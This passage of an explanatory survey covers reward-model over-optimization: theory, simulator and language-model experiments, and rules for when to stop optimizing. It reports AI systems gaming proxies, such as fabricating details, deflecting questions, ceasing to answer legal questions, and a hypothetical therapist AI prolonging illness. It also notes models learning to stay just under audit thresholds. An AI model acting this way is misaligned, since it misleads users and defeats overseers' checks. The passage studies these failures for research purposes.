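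Their result for limited optimization pressure is more encouraging. They prove that for any nonzero amount of information the proxy is allowed to carry, some proxy and some positive level of pressure do better than the uninformed baseline, provided only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". The optimizer in this theorem applies a tilt, so by the covariance rule the proxy needs only a slight positive covariance with true reward. The theorem does not give the right amount of pressure or the size of the gain, which may be tiny.

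### Rewarding steps towards a goal

A proxy that omits nothing can also fail badly if it slightly rewards the wrong thing. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) consider proxies that reward progress towards a goal as though that progress were valuable in itself. Their example has three states. The common state has a true reward of 0. An agent that tries to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step and reaches an intermediate state, which has a true reward of −1. From there it can stay or move to the goal, which has a large true reward M. After the goal it returns to the common state.

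Suppose ε = 0.01 and M = 100. The best policy always moves on. It spends most of its time waiting in the common state and earns an average of

ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε) = 0.97 per step.

The proxy equals the true reward except in the intermediate state, where it gives +1 instead of −1, an error of 2 points on a scale that runs to 100. An agent that always moves on gets an average proxy reward of 0.99, while one that stops at the intermediate state and stays there gets 1. An agent that optimizes the proxy therefore stays, and its average true reward drops from 0.97, the highest possible, to −1, the lowest possible.

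The example is so sensitive because the agent cannot return to the goal often but can stay in the intermediate state indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues prove that under these conditions, with M large enough and ε small enough, any fixed degree of confusion between a state's reward and its value (the reward an agent can expect from there) leads to the same failure. With the numbers above, a proxy that mixes 98% reward with slightly more than 2% value is enough to cause it.

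Common methods of training reward models make this confusion likely. People who compare two short clips of an agent's behaviour tend to prefer the one that ends in a promising position, but the usual method assumes that they judge only what happens in the clips. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps in this forward-looking way, and the data are unlimited, the learned reward equals value plus a constant, with no separate term for the true reward. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of value and true reward.

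Something like this has happened at least once, in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must climb a ladder on the way to fetching a key. Agents trained on a reward model learned from human feedback climbed to the top rung and stayed there, collecting proxy reward indefinitely. The more serious examples are hypothetical, such as an AI therapist that keeps a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder practising short periods of restraint, because a cured patient would bring it no further reward.

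The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect that real reward models rarely fit their exact definition of confusing reward with value. Designers who write the reward by hand can give credit for progress without this risk if they take the credit back whenever the agent retreats, because an agent that makes progress and then waits earns nothing for waiting.

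## What has been measured, and when to stop

The bounds and theorems so far describe what could happen to true utility. To find out what happens in practice, researchers have to run an optimizer at several levels of optimization pressure and measure average proxy reward and average true utility at each level. The proxy is easy to measure, but every experiment needs a stand-in for true utility, and the choice of stand-in limits what the experiment can show.

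### Simulators

In a simulator, researchers can define the true reward themselves. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (*The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, 2022) did this for motorway traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on nine flawed proxies and varied the optimization pressure mainly by changing the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

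| Setting | Flaw in the proxy | Does true reward fall? | Is the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Penalizes health costs too little | No | |
| COVID-19 | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
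| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | |
| Diabetes | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

True reward fell under five of the nine proxies as the networks grew. In four of those cases it dropped sharply at a particular network size, where the agent switched to a different strategy. In the traffic simulator, for example, smaller networks let cars merge by slightly slowing the others, while larger ones stopped the merging cars altogether.

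The count depends on how optimization pressure is applied. Both Riverraid proxies look harmless in the table, but when Pan and colleagues trained agents for longer on a proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight, true reward rose and then fell.

Proxy and true reward were positively correlated in most of the settings, including some where true reward fell. The exception was the setting that used average speed as a proxy for commute time. Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation between nearly the same two quantities, but they measured it under a policy that resembles ordinary driving, whereas Pan and colleagues measured it under agents in training.

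The diabetes case shows the weakness of a true reward that researchers write themselves. The proxy measures the patient's health risk, while the true reward measures the cost of insulin plus the expected cost of hospital visits. Larger networks reduced the risk further, but the extra insulin, at $0.32 a unit, cost more than the emergency visits it prevented, at $1,350 each. A patient with good insurance would consider that an improvement. The experiment shows that optimizing one sensible score can lower another, but the researchers decided which score to treat as the true reward.

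Pan and colleagues built all nine proxies to be flawed, so five out of nine is also not an estimate of how often proxies fail. Karwowski and colleagues sampled more widely. They generated small decision problems, such as mazes, cliff-edge walks and random networks of states, and drew two random rewards for each. They used one as the true reward and mixed it with the other in varying proportions to make ten proxies, ranging from very close to the true reward to unrelated to it. Across 30,400 data points, true reward ended below its highest value in 19.3% of experiments.

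That figure counts any drop, however small. The measure subtracts the final true reward from the highest one along the path, so it would also count a run that declined from the start. The figure also depends on the mix of proxies, since a sample with proxies farther from the true reward would probably contain more drops. Still, it shows that the pattern can occur without a carefully designed exploit, and that most of these random proxies caused no drop.

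### Gold reward models

Gao and colleagues needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

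If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and gold reward starts at zero, these formulas fit the measured curves:

best-of-n: gold reward = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d (α − β log d).

Here α and β are fitted coefficients, and this β is not the tilting parameter. A high α means a fast early gain, and a high β means the gain soon erodes. The turning point is where the derivative is zero.

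| Method | Distance d at the peak | Gold reward at the peak | KL at which the whole gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | α/(2β) | α²/(4β) | 4 times the KL at the peak |
| Reinforcement learning | exp(α/β − 1) | β exp(α/β − 1) | About 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

Larger proxies had a smaller β. Under best-of-n, halving β with α fixed doubles the height of the peak and quadruples the KL at which it occurs. Under reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for proxies of every size, so the only advantage of a larger proxy was its smaller β.

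More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the data raised gold reward substantially, whereas training four times on the same data made no difference. The larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from optimization than the smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

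The best evidence for the best-of-n formula is that Gao and colleagues chose it using data from up to 1,000 draws, and it correctly predicted the results when they ran the experiment with up to 60,000. But if the gold score has a lower limit, neither formula can be right at every level of optimization pressure, because both predict that the score eventually falls without limit. Both also have exactly one peak for any positive α and β, so a good fit over the measured range can't show whether the gold score changes direction again beyond it.

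*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to methods such as direct preference optimization, which use no separate reward model. The stand-in for true utility is how often GPT-4 prefers the trained model's answer. The formula has half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, the same form as the best-of-n formula, fits about as well. The data therefore support a rise and fall more firmly than they support either equation.

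A gold model makes thousands of measurements practical, but it may resemble the proxies too closely. Gao and colleagues built both from GPT-3 models and warn that different reward models' scores are substantially correlated. If the gold model shares a proxy's mistakes, exploiting them raises both scores, so the measured fall is smaller than the one people would notice.

### Best-of-n with trained proxies

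Khalaf and colleagues used the same design with open models. Their gold model, AlpacaRM, was trained on human preferences. They trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labeled by AlpacaRM, either leaving the labels correct or corrupting a quarter of them to imitate disagreement among raters. They then applied best-of-n to 12,600 responses for each of 800 prompts.

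In some runs, true reward rose and then fell with more draws, a pattern that was more pronounced when labels were corrupted or there was less training data. In others, it declined from the second draw on. In a few, it rose suddenly only at high numbers of draws, which Khalaf and colleagues call reward grokking and do not explain.

A rise and then a fall in true utility is only one of the outcomes that trained reward models produce. Training on more data did not always improve the curve. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a proxy trained on little data may give a deceptive early gain, while a proxy trained on more data can show its errors immediately.

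### Current language models

Developers now often train language models on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that another model checks one by one. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models this way on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much, graded the same answers on a separate benchmark.

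In the medical run with the largest model, the two judges' scores rose together until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. The training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The table lists the stronger judge's scores for all the models.

| Model size | Medical, peak | Medical, average over steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
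| 8 billion | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| 4 billion | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |

The medical losses are modest, but in science the models lost between a quarter and a third of their peak score. Yang and colleagues point out that a stronger judge with a constant bias, such as one that always marks 10 points too low, would shift its curve without changing the shape. A bias that varies with the answers could change the shape. If Claude marks down a style that the model gradually adopts, part of the fall reflects that bias. Yang and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the main cause, because the trained models' answers became more uniform and template-like.

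In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) use the economists' word "rent" for the part of the proxy gain that does not reflect true quality. They tested three families of language models, with two gold reward models standing in for true quality. Rent made up between 41% and 66% of the proxy gain, while gold reward levelled off rather than falling.

The average gold score stayed flat while behaviour changed greatly. One proxy rewarded confident specifics, and in 97% to 100% of tests, models trained on it invented details about things that do not exist. Another, matched to the first in accuracy, rewarded displays of diligence, and models trained on it deflected 67% to 98% of factual questions. Anyone who cares mainly about factual accuracy would call the first result a collapse. If a gold score stays level when models almost always fabricate details in these tests, it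 probably leaves out something its users want.

The stand-in matters even more in *Better Call Reward*, where Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a proxy that counts citations, legal jargon and words. They tested it on 320 yes-or-no legal questions with known answers. During training the proxy rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while true reward, which gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, stayed near zero throughout.

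| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Wrong | 40.0% | 3.7% |
| No answer | 10.0% | 89.1% |
| Average true reward | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The model had almost stopped answering. The signed score stalled because right and wrong answers disappeared together, but plain accuracy fell by 43 points. If a missing answer were worth more than about 0.08, perhaps because silence is safer than bad advice, average true reward would have risen.

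Even the cause is uncertain. The proxy rewards length, and the model's responses grew until they reached a limit of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model was instructed to put its answer at the end, so the limit may have cut it off. Sahoo and Shenk used one model and one training run, and their proxy doesn't measure correctness at all, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about better proxies. The covariance rule would predict the flat signed score, since the correlation between proxy and true reward was −0.02 at the end of training.

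Gao and colleagues' formula suggests that updating the proxy during training should help. If the coefficients stay the same and a developer retrains the reward model at k equally spaced points, gold reward under reinforcement learning rises by βd log k. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reports a less encouraging test, which used an expert model's scores to stand in for true utility. Each update brought the proxy back into agreement with the expert, but when the proxy had learned only from numerical scores, training over-optimized it again within 200 steps every time. Over-optimization was much less of a problem when the proxy also learned from the expert's written feedback.

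### Why the proxy's curve is not enough

Most developers see the proxy at every step and true utility rarely or never. Under tilting, they cannot find the turning point from the proxy alone, because E[r] depends on the base policy and the proxy rewards but not on u. Any proxy curve is therefore consistent with any true utility, including the mirror-image utility 2r − u, which rises where u falls.

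The school's three-action table shows how much this leaves open. Keep the base policy and the proxy rewards as they were, and change only the exploit's true utility, w. Then

E[u] = (9t + w t²) / (90 + 9t + t²),

and the turning point solves 90 + 20wt + (w − 1)t² = 0.

| True utility of the exploit | Where E[u] peaks | E[r] at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | Never, it keeps rising | |
| 0.5 | t ≈ 26.7 | 1.60 |
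| 0 | t ≈ 9.5 | 1.00 |
| −1 | t ≈ 3.4 | 0.40 |
| −5 | At the start, it only falls | 0.11 |

The E[r] curve is identical in every row. A head teacher who sees average proxy reward reach 1.00 might be at the best possible point, well past it or still far from it. To find out which, someone has to judge the exploit by its true utility.

Yang and colleagues found the same thing in their experiments. Their remedy, rubric dropout, leaves a random part of each rubric out of the reward at every step, so the model cannot rely on satisfying the same criteria every time. In science, the largest model averaged 94.8% on its training reward without dropout and 95.7% with about half the criteria dropped, but the stronger judge gave the two versions 50.4% and 57.4%. In medicine, the version with the slightly lower training reward scored higher with the stronger judge.

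Someone who knows the system can still get a hint from the proxy curve that true reward may have fallen. In Pan and colleagues' sudden transitions, proxy reward jumped at the same network size where true reward dropped. A jump is a good reason to look at what the agent is doing, but proxy reward would also jump if the agent found a better legitimate strategy.

### Three rules for stopping

Any rule for stopping therefore needs information from outside the proxy. The rules below ask for very different amounts of it.

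| Rule | What the developer must know | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| HedgeTune (Khalaf and colleagues) | The true reward of a sample of outputs | Ignores exploits that the sample lacks |
| Early stopping (Karwowski and colleagues) | An upper limit on the angle between proxy and true reward | Often stops too early |
| "Chill optimization" (Neth) | Whether true utility is rising or falling | Reacts only after a fall has begun |

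HedgeTune chooses the number of draws for best-of-n before anyone uses the system. The developer collects outputs from the base policy, scores each with both the proxy and the true reward, and ranks them by proxy reward from 0 to 1. If Q(v) is the average true reward at rank v, HedgeTune looks for the n at which

∫ Q(v) (1 + n log v) vⁿ⁻¹ dv = 0.

The left side is the slope of average true reward as n grows. The factor 1 + n log v is positive for outputs ranked above exp(−1/n) and negative for those ranked below it. At 100 draws, the equation therefore compares the true reward of the top 1% of outputs with that of the outputs below them.

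Khalaf and colleagues tested the idea on 60,000 summaries of a single online post, after corrupting the proxy for the top-scoring ones. When they corrupted only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned setting gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n at around 50 draws or more.

The rule's main weakness is rare exploits. For the school's table, the right answer is 17 draws. If a sample of 100 lessons contains two exploits instead of one, and the share of ordinary lessons is right, the rule gives 11 draws and loses about 0.04 of true utility. If the sample contains no exploits, the rule gives no turning point, so the number of draws is set as high as possible and true utility falls towards −1. A sample of 500 lessons cuts the risk of missing the exploit from 37% to below 1%, but someone has to judge all 500. For an exploit that appears once in a million outputs, no practical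 sample would be large enough.

HedgeTune also relies on the theorem that true reward turns at most once, which is false without a further condition. Without it, a point where the slope is zero can be a second peak or even a trough. A developer can avoid this problem without collecting more data, because the same scored sample gives an estimate of average true reward at every n up to roughly the sample's size. The developer can then plot the whole curve and choose its highest point.

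One way to take fewer measurements is to score outputs only at light optimization pressure and extrapolate with a fitted curve. Gao and colleagues' successful prediction for 60,000 draws suggests that this sometimes works. But it is risky because true reward can drop suddenly with little warning, as Pan and colleagues found.

### Stopping on a bound

Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule requires no true-reward scores during training. It uses the rate at which the optimizer gains proxy reward per unit of distance in visit counts, which never increases under steepest ascent. Training stops when this rate falls below sin θ times the rate in the proxy's direction, where θ is an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and true rewards.

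In the earlier drilling example, r and u are 60 degrees apart, and the rate halves from 1.41 to 0.71 when ordinary lessons run out. With θ = 60°, the threshold is 1.22. The rate drops below it when ordinary lessons run out, so the school stops then, when average true utility is at its peak.

With true utilities of 1, 0 and 2, which are also 60 degrees from r, the rule stops at the same place, with an average true utility of 1.33. Here, though, continuing would have raised the average to 2. The rule can't distinguish this case from the one where continuing lowers true utility, so it stops in both. In Karwowski and colleagues' simulations, the rule prevented every fall in true utility, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment.

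Underestimating the angle is more dangerous. If the school believed that r and u were at most 20 degrees apart, the threshold would be 0.48, and it would continue past the peak. When the bound is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result may be as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of true reward, but collecting these takes much of the effort that the rule seemed to avoid. For a language model, the rule would also require calculating distances between policies over an astronomical number of possible texts.

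### Stopping when things get worse

Neth proposes choosing the best available proxy, optimizing it until true utility starts to fall, then stopping to find a better proxy and beginning again. He calls this "chill optimization". It needs neither a bound nor a measure of how good things are, so it suits public policy, where people may notice that schools are getting worse without being able to say by how much.

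He acknowledges that the rule doesn't guarantee the best outcome or even an improvement, because true utility may fall from the first step. The rule also stops at a temporary dip, even if true utility would later recover. Some effects appear only after a delay, and a fall may have nothing to do with the optimizer, as when a natural disaster hits during a reform. With an AI system, the operator must also be able to switch it off.

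Even the direction of change in true utility is hard to detect near a peak. In the school's original table, average true utility falls from 0.143 at t = 3 to 0.125 at t = 5. For that difference to equal two standard errors, the school would have to judge about 8,600 lessons at each pressure. The fall from t = 3 to t = 10 needs only about 120 lessons at each, but a school that judges so few will stop late, because by t = 10 the policy is already worse than the base policy.

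Scores from Yang and colleagues' second judge show how much such monitoring could help. In science, the largest model scored 67.5% at its peak near step 200 and about 46% at step 600, so stopping near the peak would have preserved more than 20 points. Rubric dropout without stopping preserved much less, averaging at most 57.4% late in training. The true benefit of stopping is probably a little smaller, because the highest score among 30 checkpoints is partly due to luck.

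Checks can also become targets if their results feed back into training. Wang and colleagues report that frequent audits reduce rent, but they found a first sign that models learn to stay just below the threshold that triggers a targeted audit. A check that shares features with the proxy may fail even if models don't learn to evade it. Sahoo and Shenk designed a score to detect answers that merely look lawyerly, but it depended almost entirely on length, which their proxy rewarded. After training, nearly every answer scored close to the maximum, so the score no longer helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

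Pan and colleagues tried to detect harmful policies without measuring true reward. Their detectors compared each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy whose behaviour was acceptable, and flagged policies that differed too much. They tested three detectors on five tasks, scoring each by the chance that it rated a harmful policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one. Guessing would score 50%. The best result on any task was 88.9%, but each detector scored below 60% on at least one task. The detectors measure how much behaviour has changed, and an improvement can change it as much as an exploit can.
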